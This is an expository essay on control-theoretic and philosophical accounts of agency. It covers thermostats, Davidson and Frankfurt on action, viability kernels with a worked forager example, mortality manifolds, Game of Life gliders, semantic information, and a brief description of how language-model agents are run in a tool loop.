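# Agency as Staying Viable and Keeping Commitments: Control-Theoretic and Philosophical Accounts

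## Feedback, action and what makes something an agent

Agency is the capacity to act, and an agent is anything that has it. People are the usual example, but biologists also apply the word to bacteria, economists to firms and computer scientists to programs. No definition is generally accepted. Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023) point out in *A minimalist account of agency in physics* that, in the loosest sense, even a river wearing away its banks exerts agency. The strictest accounts reserve the word for systems with some degree of consciousness.

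Two families of theory lie between those extremes. In the first, which comes from control theory, theoretical biology and cybernetics (the study of regulation in animals and machines), an agent is a system that acts to keep itself within the limits in which it can survive. In the second, which comes from the philosophy of action, an agent is a system that commits itself to intentions and plans and carries them out. The two developed largely separately. Control theorists started from the feedback loop, and philosophers of action from the difference between what a person does and what merely happens to her. Which systems count as agents has become a practical question since companies began using the name "agents" to sell language models that carry out long tasks.

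### The thermostat

A thermostat that heats one room is a textbook example of a controller. The *state* of the room is what you need to know about it now to predict how it will change, given future influences. Here, the indoor temperature is enough. A *disturbance* is an influence on the state that the controller does not choose, such as the weather. The *reference value*, or set point, is the value at which the controller is meant to hold the state, such as 20 °C. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or the probabilities of actions, for each situation. The thermostat's simple policy is to turn the heater on when the temperature is below 20 °C and off otherwise.

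Let x be the indoor temperature, d the temperature outside, and u the heater's setting, 1 for on and 0 for off. Suppose that every ten minutes the room loses a twentieth of the difference between indoors and outdoors, and that the heater, when on, adds 1.5 degrees. Then

x(t+1) = x(t) − 0.05 · (x(t) − d(t)) + 1.5 · u(t), where u(t) = 1 if x(t) < 20, and 0 otherwise.

This is a *feedback loop*, in which the temperature determines the heater's setting and the heater changes the temperature. Engineers call the feedback negative because the heater's action opposes the deviation from the reference value.

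A thermostat's feedback loop gives it an advantage over a timer when the outside temperature changes. At 5 °C outside, a room at 20 °C loses 0.75 degrees every ten minutes, so the heater has to run half the time. A timer that ran it half the time would work just as well while the outside temperature stayed at 5 °C. If the outside temperature then fell to 0 °C, the room on the timer would cool to 15 °C. The thermostat would run the heater two thirds of the time and keep the room close to 20 °C, although no part of it measures the outside temperature. This heater can keep the room at most 30 degrees warmer than the air outside, so below −10 °C it runs continuously and the room still cools below 20 °C.

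A thermostat has something like a goal, detects how far the temperature is from it, acts to close the gap and keeps doing so when conditions change. People explain what an agent is in much the same terms. Yet few would call a thermostat an agent, so anyone who explains agency in terms of regulation must either show why it isn't one or accept that it is.

In artificial intelligence, a thermostat counts as an agent, at least as a matter of terminology. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (Adlam, McQueen and Waegell, 2025) describes the five kinds of agent in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook. A thermostat is a standard example of the most basic kind, the "simple reflex agent". The second kind is a reflex agent with a simple internal model, such as a robot vacuum cleaner that keeps track of where it has been. The third, a goal-based agent, compares possible actions until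 it finds one that reaches the goal. The fourth, a utility-based agent, scores the outcomes and takes the action with the best expected score, and the fifth is an agent that learns.

Adlam and her co-authors use a narrower sense of "agent". They require an agent to build a model of the world, use it to evaluate alternative actions, and be able to reliably perform the one with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of an action's outcomes weighted by their probabilities. If the chance of rain is 0.8, and walking to work is worth −5 in the rain and +5 in the dry, walking has an expected utility of −3, and the agent takes the bus if the bus has a higher one. A thermostat doesn't compare actions this way, so it isn't an agent in this sense.

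That excludes the thermostat by requiring sophistication, which is probably not what the thermostat lacks. A heating system with a weather forecast, a model of the building and an expected-utility calculation would be a much better controller, but it would still keep the room at a temperature that somebody else wants. A less demanding criterion risks including too much. Barzegar and colleagues require only that a system process information and model its surroundings with a view to further interaction, and they accept that a system of four electrons could have enough structure for that. *Agency as Internal Control* (Babcock and McShea, 2024) treats agency as a matter of degree, which depends on how many levels of control are nested inside the system and how deep they go. On that measure the thermostat would have very little agency, which is at least close to the ordinary judgement.

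### Actions and their causes

Most philosophers of action have started from people instead. Pacherie (2026) observes in *Agency* that those who take intentional human action as the model case find it hard to say anything positive about simpler forms of agency. *Why people are atypical agents*, a paper in the journal *Philosophical Papers*, recommends taking insects and other simple systems governed by feedback as the prototype, and counting people as agents only by extension, much as we do countries and corporations. But a thermostat is also a simple system governed by feedback, so this approach makes the thermostat problem more pressing.

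Philosophers start from Ludwig Wittgenstein's question of what is left when the fact that my arm goes up is subtracted from the fact that I raise my arm. If a sleeper's arm goes up because someone tickles him, he has not raised it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, perhaps the most widely held theory is that the difference lies in what caused the movement. Donald Davidson gave this theory its modern form in a 1963 paper, which opens his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001).

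Davidson held that anyone who acts for a reason has a *pro attitude* (a desire, urge, principle or the like) towards actions of a certain kind and believes that this action is of that kind. He called this pair of attitudes the *primary reason* and claimed that it causes the action. For example, a woman flips a switch because she wants the light on and believes that the switch will turn it on. She also unknowingly alerts a prowler that she is home. For Davidson, she has done one thing that can be described in several ways. It is intentional under the description "turning on the light" but not under "alerting the prowler". A bodily movement is an action if there is at least one description under which the person's primary reason both causes and explains it.

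Davidson agreed with his opponents that reasons make sense of actions, but he thought causes were also needed, because a person can have a reason for doing something, do it, and still not do it for that reason. Many of his opponents thought that a reason explains an action by making sense of it, and that this is different from citing a cause. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Larry goes to Gus the barber. He wants a haircut, and he also wants a bottle of cream soda, which he believes Gus has. Either desire makes sense of the trip, but Larry may have gone only for the haircut. Davidson's explanation is that the desire for a haircut caused him to go and the desire for cream soda did not. Philosophers who reject causal theories have to draw this distinction some other way, and some of them appeal to what the person would have done without one of the reasons.

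Davidson supplied the best-known counterexample to a simple causal definition. In a 1973 paper, he imagined a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This want and belief would give him a reason to let go, but they unnerve him so much that his hands loosen without his intending it. Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain* because the causes and the outcome fit the definition, but the causes produce the outcome in the wrong way. The deviation can also occur outside the body. In a case Davidson took from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at his victim and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death.

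Davidson was unsure whether a definition could cover the pig example, and he thought the climber example posed an insurmountable problem. He wrote that he despaired "of spelling out" how attitudes must cause an action if they are to rationalise it. He still believed that actions have such causes, but he gave up hope of a complete definition in causal terms.

Alfred Mele and Paul Moser tried to exclude such accidents by requiring that an intentional action follow the agent's plan. This rules out the case of the pigs, since the gunman had not planned a stampede. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, replies that a fluke can satisfy any plan, however detailed. Suppose Ian plans the path of his bullet to the last centimetre, and an invisible superhero grabs the bullet halfway and steers it along exactly that path. Everything goes according to plan, but Ian has not killed anyone,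 because he did not control the bullet.

A different repair adds feedback to the causal theory by requiring that the movement be sensitive to how things are going. The climber's hands would have opened in the same way if the rope had been stickier, or if he had learned that a safety latch fastened the rope to his hips, whereas someone letting go on purpose would have adjusted. No proposal is generally accepted, but this one identifies what is wrong in the climber's case.

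### Frankfurt on guidance

In *The Problem of Action* (1978), which Di Nucci builds on, Harry Frankfurt granted that actions have causes, as other events do, but denied that a particular causal history makes them actions. For him, whether a movement is an action depends on whether it is under the person's guidance while it is happening.

Frankfurt explained guidance in terms of purposive behaviour. Behaviour is purposive when its course can be adjusted to compensate for interfering forces, and when whatever explains the interference does not also explain the adjustment. The second condition requires a separate mechanism to make the adjustment. A leaf that swings round a stone in a stream does not meet this condition, because the same water carries it towards the stone and past it.

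The mechanism need not do anything. In Frankfurt's example, a driver's car coasts downhill, moved only by gravity. The driver is content with its speed and direction and may never touch the wheel or the brake. He still guides the car, because he "was prepared to intervene if necessary" and was in a position to do so more or less effectively. The climber on the rope does not guide his hands in this way, because when they open he is in no state to stop them or to open them further.

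Frankfurt's account is a theory of control, and he used the term "negative feedback" for the signal that would trigger a correction. His coasting driver is like a thermostat on a mild day, when the room stays above 20 °C by itself and the heater never switches on. The thermostat is still regulating the room, because it would switch the heater on if the temperature fell too low. In both cases, control consists in what would happen under a disturbance, so a record of what did happen may not show it.

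Guidance does not require beliefs or desires, so Frankfurt's account can cover simpler creatures than Davidson's can. Frankfurt counted spiders as agents. But without that requirement, thermostats would count too. Carter cites Frankfurt's example of a purposive movement that is not an action. The pupil of an eye widens when the light fades, but a mechanism in the body guides it rather than the person. Feedback is present both in the pupil and in a hand that reaches for a lamp. To separate them, Frankfurt needs to distinguish guidance by the agent from guidance by a mechanism inside the agent, and the definition of purposive behaviour does not provide that distinction.

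Di Nucci wants guidance to be sufficient for agency as well as necessary. He suggests explaining it through a person's abilities and dispositions, but leaves the full theory for elsewhere. A later review, *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021), finds the existing versions of the theory problematic and turns instead to Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that people know their own intentional actions without observing them.

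### Two questions and four examples

If thermostats, the pupils of our eyes and people all regulate something, then what makes only some of them agents must be a feature of the regulation, and there are two candidates for that feature.

One question is whose standard the system serves. A thermostat holds a room at 20 °C because someone turned a dial, and it would hold 12 °C just as well. A cold room is bad for the people in it, not for the thermostat. A *norm* is a standard by which a system's states or acts can go well or badly, and it is the system's own if it arises from the system's organisation rather than from a designer or user. Engineers do not usually require a system to have its own norms. Russell and Norvig's diagram of a learning agent, reproduced in Dubberly Design Office's *Intelligent Agents and Multi Agent Systems* (2024), includes a "performance standard" that the designer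 provides. Theorists of viability look for an agent's own norms in the limits it must stay within to survive.

A thermostat and a person also differ in what holds them to a standard over time. A thermostat keeps its set point because no part of the device can change it, but a person can drop an aim whenever she likes and often has a good excuse to. Philosophers such as Michael Bratman explain why she persists by appealing to her intentions and plans, which settle what she will do and resist reconsideration.

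Four examples will serve to test the answers. The thermostat is the simplest.

The second is a bacterium that swims towards sugar. *Escherichia coli* swims fairly straight for a while, then tumbles on the spot and sets off in a random new direction. It tumbles less often when the sugar concentration has risen over the past few seconds, so on average it drifts up the gradient. This policy is hardly longer than the thermostat's, but the bacterium lives on what it finds and dies if it finds too little. It has no beliefs in Davidson's sense, so it performs no actions in his sense. But Barzegar and colleagues report that it meets the conditions for "minimal agency" that Xabier Barandiaran and his co-authors proposed in 2009.

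The third example is a woman with a plan. In January she decided to finish her thesis by June, and on a warm evening in April she stays at her desk although she would rather go out. Like the bacterium, she has a body to keep alive, but that doesn't help explain why she stays.

The last is the language-model agent, as developers build it in 2026. Its core is a language model, a neural network that takes in text and gives probabilities for what comes next. An ordinary program, often called the harness, runs the model in a loop. The harness supplies a text containing the developer's standing instructions, the user's task and a list of tools, such as a web browser, a file system or a command line for running code. The model's output usually includes some written reasoning and a request to use a tool. The harness carries out the request, appends the result to the text and runs the model again.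 The loop may repeat a few times or thousands of times, until the model produces a final answer or the run reaches a limit on time or cost. Because the model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, the harness replaces older material with summaries, and the agent can write notes to files and read them later. Some agents start more copies of the model and give them parts of the task. The network's weights, the numbers set by training, normally don't change during the run.

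The control-theoretic terms fit this arrangement fairly well. The state is the accumulated text together with the files, web pages and programs the agent is working on. The model, as the harness runs it, is the policy, and error messages and test results are the feedback. A user who watches the run and can stop it resembles Frankfurt's driver. She need not be the only one in control, since Di Nucci allows that two parties can have guidance over the same event. The reference value is harder to identify because it is set by a sentence rather than a dial. The model has to interpret an instruction such as "fix this bug without changing anything else" afresh in every round. If a summary leaves out "without changing anything else", the loop continues with a different reference value.

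## Viability: staying within the limits of survival

Theorists who tie agency to survival replace the thermostat's set point with limits a system must stay within to keep existing. In *Viability Space Decomposition*, McShaffrey and Beer (2026) trace the idea to W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics.

### Essential variables

Ashby wanted to define survival in terms of what an experimenter can measure. A man is largely unaffected if his hair shortens from four inches to one, but he soon dies if his systolic blood pressure drops from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30. Ashby called blood pressure an *essential variable*, a quantity that must stay within limits for the system to survive. Essential variables also depend on one another. When a rat's pulse stops, its breathing soon stops and its body cools to room temperature.

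An experimenter can look for the essential variables by disturbing one variable at a time and watching whether the animal recovers or whether the disturbance grows until the animal has turned into something very different. Ashby admitted that the results would not divide an animal's variables sharply into essential and inessential ones, but he thought a rough order of importance was enough.

Together, the limits on the essential variables define the *viability region*, the set of states in which the system counts as alive or intact. With two essential variables, each with a lower and upper limit, the region is a rectangle. A limit can also apply to a combination of variables. If a cell bursts when the total concentration of two substances is too high, that limit cuts a corner off the rectangle. Variables that don't matter to survival in themselves, such as where an animal is standing, can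 take any value within the region.

Ashby called behaviour adaptive if it keeps the essential variables within their limits. In his example, a kitten walks up to a fire and burns itself, but as an experienced cat it moves closer when the fire burns low and backs away when it flares up. To explain how the kitten learns this, he added a second feedback loop that changes the controller itself. Shivering and sweating are adaptive in the same sense as the cat's movements, although they happen inside the body. By Ashby's test, room temperature is not an essential variable of the thermostat.

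### The viability kernel

A skydiver whose parachute has failed may have a normal temperature and plenty of oxygen in her blood. She is inside the viability region, but nothing she can do will keep her there. The French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed viability theory, described in his 1991 book *Viability Theory*, to distinguish states like hers from states from which it is possible to stay in the region.

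Suppose that time passes in steps. Let x(t) be the state at step t, u(t) the action taken then, U the set of available actions, and f the rule that gives the next state:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)).

Let K be the viability region. The *viability kernel* of K is the set of states from which at least one course of action keeps the system in K indefinitely. In symbols, much as *VBOC* (2023), a paper on robot arms, has it:

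Viab(K) = { x(0) ∈ K : there are actions u(0), u(1), u(2), … in U such that x(t) ∈ K for every t ≥ 0 }.

This definition refers to endless sequences of actions, which nobody can check one by one. Liniger and Lygeros (2017), in *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory*, use an equivalent definition that needs only one step at a time. A set of states is a *viability domain* if, from every state in it, at least one action leads to a state that is also in it. The kernel is the largest closed viability domain inside K. ("Closed" means that the set includes its own edge, which matters only when the states form a continuum.)

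The one-step definition leads directly to an algorithm. Begin with the whole region and repeatedly discard the states from which every action leads out of what remains:

K₀ = K

Kₙ₊₁ = { x ∈ Kₙ : f(x, u) ∈ Kₙ for some u in U }.

After n rounds, the remaining states are exactly the ones from which the system can survive at least n more steps. *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011) calls this set the viability kernel until time n. The set can only shrink as n grows, and it always contains the true kernel, so it gives an upper bound, while any viability domain gives a lower bound. If the number of states is finite, the algorithm has reached the kernel once a round removes nothing. With infinitely many states it may never finish, but under mild conditions the kernel consists of the states that no round removes.

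### A forager

One example is a forager on a line of five positions, numbered 0 to 4, with food at position 0. While alive, it has 1 to 4 units of energy, so there are 20 living states. At each step it stays put or moves to a neighbouring position, and either action uses 1 unit of energy. It dies when its energy reaches 0. If it ends a step at position 0 with at least 1 unit left, the food restores its energy to 4.

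Write (3, 4) for position 3 and energy 4. K₀ contains all 20 states, and the algorithm then proceeds as follows.

- Round 1 removes the five states with energy 1, because any step uses up the last unit. Even (0, 1) goes, since the food helps only a forager that is still alive at the end of the step. This leaves 15 states.
- Round 2 removes (2, 2), (3, 2) and (4, 2). From there the forager cannot reach the food in one step, so it must end up with energy 1 in a state that has already gone. The states (0, 2) and (1, 2) stay, because the forager can end the step at the food with 1 unit left. This leaves 12.
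- Round 3 removes (3, 3) and (4, 3), from which the forager can get no closer than (2, 2) and (3, 2). The state (2, 3) stays, because it leads to (1, 2). This leaves 10.
- Round 4 removes (4, 4), which leads only to (3, 3) or (4, 3). This leaves 9.
- Round 5 removes nothing, so these nine states are the kernel.

Each number in the table is the round in which the algorithm removes that state, and also the step by which the forager, starting there, will be dead whatever it does.

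| Energy | Position 0 | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | safe | safe | safe | safe | 4 |
| 3 | safe | safe | safe | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | safe | safe | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

From (3, 4), the forager can walk through (2, 3) and (1, 2), reach the food with 1 unit left, and stay there forever. From (3, 3), the same walk takes it through (2, 2) and (1, 1), and it reaches position 0 with nothing left. At (3, 3) it is doomed, although it will still be alive two steps later and has more energy than at (1, 2), which is safe. The distance of an essential variable from its limit is therefore a poor guide to how safe the system is. Safety depends on whether the forager has at least 2 units and more units than steps to walk.

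### Surviving and doing best

Any policy that keeps the system inside the region solves a viability problem, whereas an optimisation problem requires the policy with the highest score. At (1, 4) the forager can safely move either way or stay put. At (0, 4), (0, 3), (1, 3) and (2, 4) it has two safe actions, and at each of the other four states in the kernel it has one. Choosing one safe action for each state gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 policies, all of which keep the forager alive for ever from any state in the kernel. Viability theory does not rank them. Scoring survival as 0 and death as −1 turns this into an optimisation problem, but all 48 policies then score the same.

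When something other than survival has value, the highest-scoring plan can leave the viability kernel. Suppose that each step earns the forager points equal to its new position number, and that it plans three steps ahead from (0, 4). It scores highest by walking away from the food, through (1, 3) and (2, 2) to (3, 1). This earns 6 points and keeps the forager alive for all three steps, but it dies on the fourth. A plan that stays in the kernel earns at most 2 points.

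Liniger and Lygeros dealt with the same problem in miniature race cars at ETH Zurich. An earlier controller generated many short paths, discarded those that left the track, and chose the one that took the car furthest. But the car often could not continue safely from the end of that path, for example because it was entering a bend too fast to turn. Liniger and Lygeros computed the viability kernel in advance and let the planner consider only paths that stayed within it. As long as the car behaves as the model predicts, the planner can then always find a way to continue. Planning also ran about ten times faster in preliminary tests, because there were fewer paths to consider.

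An optimiser that looked far enough ahead, and was penalised enough for dying, would avoid these mistakes too. The case for basing a theory of agency on viability is that it demands less of the agent. An agent in Adlam's sense must calculate expected utilities, but a bacterium can survive with only a policy that happens to keep it fed. The kernel can be hard to find, however. Computers usually work on a grid of sample states, which grows exponentially with the number of variables. With a hundred points per variable, the grid has ten thousand points for two variables and a trillion for six.

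A grid also introduces errors. According to *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017), the standard grid method, which Patrick Saint-Pierre developed, generally includes some states that are not in the true kernel, although their proportion falls as the grid gets finer. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) likewise warns that a grid computation may label unsafe states as safe. Such an error is dangerous. In the forager example, it would mean labelling (3, 3) as safe. Liniger and Lygeros guarded against this by treating the error as an opponent that always pushes the car in the worst direction, and keeping only the states from which the car could still stay on the track. The cars drove more safely, and their lap times rose slightly.

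The same approach works for real disturbances. If any of the forager's steps may use 2 units instead of 1, and the forager must survive even the worst case, the kernel shrinks from nine states to four: (0, 3), (0, 4), (1, 3) and (1, 4). That may be too cautious if bad luck is rare. *Stochastic viability and dynamic programming* (2010) adapts the kernel to uncertainty by requiring that the system stay within its limits with at least a given probability. If one step in a hundred uses 2 units, a forager at (3, 4) that walks straight home has a 97 per cent chance of getting the three ordinary steps in a row that it needs. Once home, it can survive even if every later step uses 2 units. With a required probability of 95 per cent, the kernel again contains all nine states.

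### Death as an event

The kernel depends on what a system could do, which may be very different from what it does. A forager that always heads for the food and stays there survives from all nine states in the kernel. One that never moves survives from three, and one that always walks away from the food survives from none. Numerical measures of agency build on such comparisons. A biologist studying a particular organism needs to know which states it will survive from, given how it behaves.

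McShaffrey and Beer work this out for organisms described by ordinary differential equations, which give the rate at which each variable changes at every moment. The equations include the organism's behaviour, so it has no further choice of action, and its present state and surroundings fix its whole future. The organism dies when its state is on the boundary of the viability region and moving outwards. If F(x) is the rate of change at the boundary point x, and n(x) is an arrow at right angles to the boundary and pointing out of the region, the condition for death is

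F(x) · n(x) > 0.

At that point, the organism's variables drop out of the model and only the environment's remain. McShaffrey and Beer distinguish death from dying, a process that takes time and happens inside the region. A state is *asymptotically viable* if an organism that starts there never meets the condition for death, and *transiently viable* if the organism eventually does. For the forager that always heads home, the nine safe states are asymptotically viable and the eleven doomed ones are transiently viable.

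The usual way to analyse such equations is to look for attractors, such as a steady state to which the system returns after small disturbances. Each attractor has a basin, the set of states that lead to it. An organism can start in the basin of a healthy attractor and still die, and McShaffrey and Beer's simplest model shows why.

The model is a cell containing two substances, each of which speeds up the production of the other from food. The cell dies if the concentration of either falls below 0.1, and it bursts if the two add up to more than 20. It has one healthy steady state, with concentrations of about 13.8 and 4.7, a total of 18.5. A cell that starts at 13 and 6.5 has a total of 19.5, which is within the limit, and it would settle at the healthy steady state if there were no upper limit. But the surplus of the second substance drives up production of the first faster than the surplus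 decays. Under the model's equations, the total passes 20 within four units of time, so the cell bursts before it reaches the steady state.

To find the border between starting points that lead to bursting and those that lead to recovery, McShaffrey and Beer look for a point on the boundary where the state moves neither outwards nor inwards but exactly along it. In this model, one such point has concentrations of about 14.84 and 5.16. A cell that reaches it grazes the limit and recovers. If you trace its path backwards in time, you get a curve with cells that will burst on one side and cells that will survive on the other. McShaffrey and Beer call this curve a *mortality manifold*. (A manifold here is a curve, a surface or its equivalent in more dimensions.)

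McShaffrey and Beer add two more kinds of border. An *ordering manifold* separates states by which limit the system will cross first. In the cell model, it runs backwards from the point where both concentrations are 0.1 and falling, and the cell runs out of a different substance on each side of it. When several organisms interact, an ordering manifold separates states by which organism will die first. A *collapse manifold* separates states by what happens to the survivors afterwards. Together with the borders from standard theory, these manifolds divide the whole viability region by outcome, and they call the resulting map a viability portrait.

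In another of their models, the cell moves along a line between two food sources, always towards the one that supplies whichever substance it has less of. McShaffrey and Beer simulated a million starting states at each of nine positions, then calculated the mortality manifolds and found two lethal regions that the simulations had missed. Most researchers assess survival by running large numbers of simulations, so this result is a good argument for calculating the manifolds instead. It is weaker evidence that such a cell is in danger, since regions that a million samples miss must be very small.

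The two-cell model is more interesting for the theory of agency. Each cell makes a single substance and dies if its concentration leaves the range from 0.1 to 10. A by-product from cell 2 stimulates cell 1, and a by-product from cell 1 inhibits cell 2. The pair can settle into a steady state at concentrations of about 7.2 and 4.7. If cell 1 dies while cell 2's concentration is above 3.15, cell 2 can survive by itself. If cell 2 dies, cell 1 has no stable state left and either runs down or bursts. Cell 1 can stay within its own limits only as part of the pair, so its own essential variables are not enough to predict whether it will live.

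These models are invented and simple enough to draw. The method quickly becomes impractical for larger systems, because each combination of living and dead organisms needs its own map. Ten organisms have 1,024 combinations, and thirty have more than a billion. McShaffrey and Beer also point out that in a model with persistent noise, the entire region becomes transiently viable, and the useful question is how long the organism can expect to live. With moderate noise, the mortality manifolds blur into narrow bands in which the expected lifespan changes steeply.

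### Who sets the limits

A survival limit is *extrinsic* if a modeller or designer stipulates it, and *intrinsic* if crossing it destroys the system through the system's own dynamics. The cell model's limit is extrinsic. The cell bursts when the total concentration reaches 20 because McShaffrey and Beer stipulated that it would, not because the model's equations break down there. The forager's limit is extrinsic too. Changing "dies at 0" to "dies at 1" would define a different forager, but we would learn nothing about foragers from the change.

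Biologists mostly work with extrinsic limits. *Matters of Life and Death in Computational Cell Biology* (McShaffrey, Agmon and Beer, 2025) reviewed how models of cells handle death and found almost no consistency. Some models never define it, and others put the details in supplementary material. Experimenters have a similar problem because they measure signs of death, not death itself. Biologists used to think a cell was committed to self-destruction once the outer membranes of its mitochondria became porous, but some cells recover if enough mitochondria survive. Neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, stay active for a while even after expelling their DNA.

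If the limits of survival are supposed to give an agent its own standard, it matters whether those limits can be derived rather than stipulated. In *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul derived them for a very simple system, and to their knowledge were the first to do so for any emergent individual. They used the Game of Life, mathematician John Conway's grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. All other cells turn off or stay off.

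The rules apply only to individual cells, but some larger patterns persist. A *glider* is a pattern of five "on" cells that changes shape from step to step and, after four steps, reappears one cell further along a diagonal. Different cells make up the glider as it moves, but the process by which the pattern produces itself persists. A collision may break the glider up into cells that still follow the same rules but no longer form a glider.

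Beer and colleagues derived the glider's limits in four stages.

1. They described the glider as a network of processes. Each process turns a cell on, turns it off, or keeps it as it was, depending on the cells around it, and its result helps to set off other processes at the next step. To allow for different surroundings, they left some cells at the glider's edge unspecified. The network has 352 processes and 5,912 links. Thirty-two of the processes do not help to set off any others and involve cells that the glider sheds as it moves.
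2. They recovered the glider's shape from the network. Each process fixes how a few neighbouring cells are arranged, and an algorithm fits the pieces together like a jigsaw puzzle. The result is 16 arrangements, which are the glider's two basic forms in four orientations and two mirror images.
3. They worked out which surroundings turn each arrangement into another of the 16. Any other surroundings destroy the glider.
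4. They applied this to every possible pattern of 78 cells, a block that covers the glider, the cells around it and a further layer around those. The outer layer matters because it affects the cells that the glider is about to move into.

A block of 78 cells has 2⁷⁸ possible patterns, about 3 × 10²³. About 1.4 × 10¹⁷ of them have a glider in the middle, and these form the viability region. In about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ of those, or roughly one in 786, the glider is still there at the next step. A glider in an empty grid travels forever, but the fraction is low because the count gives every pattern equal weight and most of the patterns crowd the glider with "on" cells.

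This region differs from an extrinsic one in several ways. In the cell model, a state on the boundary may be moving outwards, inwards or along it. In the glider's case, a pattern belongs to the boundary because the glider will be gone at the next step. The interior contains the patterns in which the glider lasts one more step, so it corresponds to what remains after one round of the kernel algorithm rather than to the kernel itself. There is also no fixed list of essential variables. Which cells matter depends on the change the glider is going through, and some lie outside the glider.

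The derived limits still depend partly on what the observer counts as the same glider. Beer and colleagues count the glider as destroyed if anything disrupts its organisation, even for a single step. If they had allowed it to fall apart and immediately re-form, the limits would have been different. This is a much smaller choice than picking a number such as 20, because the rules of the game still determine everything that follows from it.

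*Biological Organisation and Viability* (Gaul, 2025) extends the method to Larger than Life, a broader class of grid worlds, and to RealLife, a version in continuous space. The method is still far from being usable on a real cell. McShaffrey and colleagues point out that even if a computer could simulate every molecule, biologists would not know how finely to divide the cell into processes or which of those processes are fundamental to it.

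Having intrinsic limits is also not enough for agency. What counts as destroying the glider depends little on anyone's stipulation, but the glider does not regulate anything to prevent its destruction. It cannot detect the cells in the outer layer, which affect whether it survives, so it moves towards an obstacle exactly as it moves through empty space.

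## Measuring agency by its effect on survival

A bacterium's swimming helps keep it alive, but nothing a glider does has that effect. Several theorists have tried to measure this difference by changing one thing about a system, such as what it has information about or how it acts, and calculating how much its chances of survival change.

### Information that helps a system survive

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, change the information a system has about its environment and measure the effect on its survival. In standard information theory, two things carry information about each other if they are correlated, even if the correlation is useless. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call this *syntactic information*, and they call the part that a system needs to keep existing *semantic information*. Economists also separate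 useful information from the rest, but they do so by assigning a goal, such as a trader's profit. Kolchinsky and Wolpert wanted a goal that belongs to the system itself, so they chose survival.

Their method needs a *viability function* V, a number for the degree to which the system still exists at a given time. They use negative entropy:

V = −S = Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where p(x) is the probability that the system is in state x at that time, and the sum runs over all states. Entropy S is high when the probability is spread over many states. A living thing can occupy only a tiny fraction of the arrangements open to its atoms. For *E. coli*, one estimate puts the number of possible arrangements at about 2^46,000,000 for every living one. If the bacterium's entropy is high, it is therefore very unlikely to be alive.

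However, low entropy does not guarantee survival, since a frozen corpse has low entropy too. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also mention that a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so the function would not reflect one turning into the other. If the viability region is known, they suggest using the probability that the system is inside it, which is simpler.

The next step is to scramble the information. Let p(x₀, y₀) be the probability of finding the system in state x₀ and its surroundings in state y₀ at the start. Scrambling replaces this with p(x₀) · p(y₀), which keeps the same systems and the same surroundings but pairs them at random. The *viability value of information* is the difference this makes after a chosen time:

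ΔV = V(actual pairing) − V(random pairing).

Kolchinsky and Wolpert illustrate this with three thought experiments. If you moved rocks at random from field to field and waited a year, they would crumble about as fast as before, so a rock's information has very little value. If you moved hurricanes around the summertime Caribbean, they would be about as strong an hour later, so hurricanes also score low, even though, unlike rocks, they need a constant flow of energy from warm sea to cold air. But if you moved birds that had hidden food for the winter to random parts of the forest, they could not find it, and more of them would die within the year. The value can also be negative, as with a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it, which would live longer without the information.

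A hurricane's score depends on the surroundings and timescale chosen for the comparison. If the comparison covered several days and included dry land, many of the relocated hurricanes would die out, and the score would rise. Kolchinsky and Wolpert accept that the researcher makes these choices, and suggest choosing whatever gives the highest score. That rule would be more objective, but it might give hurricanes a higher score than they intended.

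The value of information does not show how much of the information matters. Suppose the forager starts at position 2 with 3 units of energy, and the food is equally likely to be at position 0 or position 4. If the forager's internal state is correlated with the food's location and sends it the right way, the forager arrives with 1 unit left and survives. If that correlation is scrambled, the forager goes the wrong way half the time and dies on the third step. One bit of information therefore raises its chance of survival from 1/2 to 1. If its internal state also carried 1,000 bits about the pattern of pebbles on the ground, it would have 1,001 bits of syntactic information but only 1 bit of semantic information.

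To separate the two, Kolchinsky and Wolpert blur the information instead of destroying it. A function φ lumps some of the possible surroundings together, so that the system's state no longer distinguishes between them. The amount of semantic information is what remains under the heaviest blurring that leaves viability unchanged:

semantic information = the smallest I(X₀; φ(Y₀)) for which V stays the same,

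where I is mutual information, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another.

They tested this on a simulated food-seeker much like the forager. It starts in the middle of five locations with log₂ 5, or 2.32, bits of information, which identify exactly where the food is. But it can eat from a neighbouring location, so it reaches the food immediately if the food is in any of the middle three. It therefore only needs to distinguish "far left", "within reach" and "far right", which takes 1.37 bits, about 60 per cent of the information it has.

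Kolchinsky and Wolpert propose that a system is an autonomous agent to the extent that it has semantic information, which is information about its environment that helps it continue to exist. A thermostat rightly scores close to zero, because it would last just as long if its information about the room were scrambled.

However, this measure can count a lucky starting arrangement as valuable information. Suppose each glider in a set starts with an obstacle behind it and open space ahead. The gliders' directions of travel are correlated with the positions of the obstacles, and re-pairing gliders and obstacles at random would make some of them collide. If viability is the probability of survival, the gliders have valuable information, although they cannot detect anything. Kolchinsky and Wolpert avoid this problem with a second version of the measure, which keeps the initial pairing and scrambles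 only the information that flows from the surroundings into the system over time. They call the part of this flow that affects viability *observed semantic information*. A bacterium that keeps measuring the sugar around it has a lot of this information.

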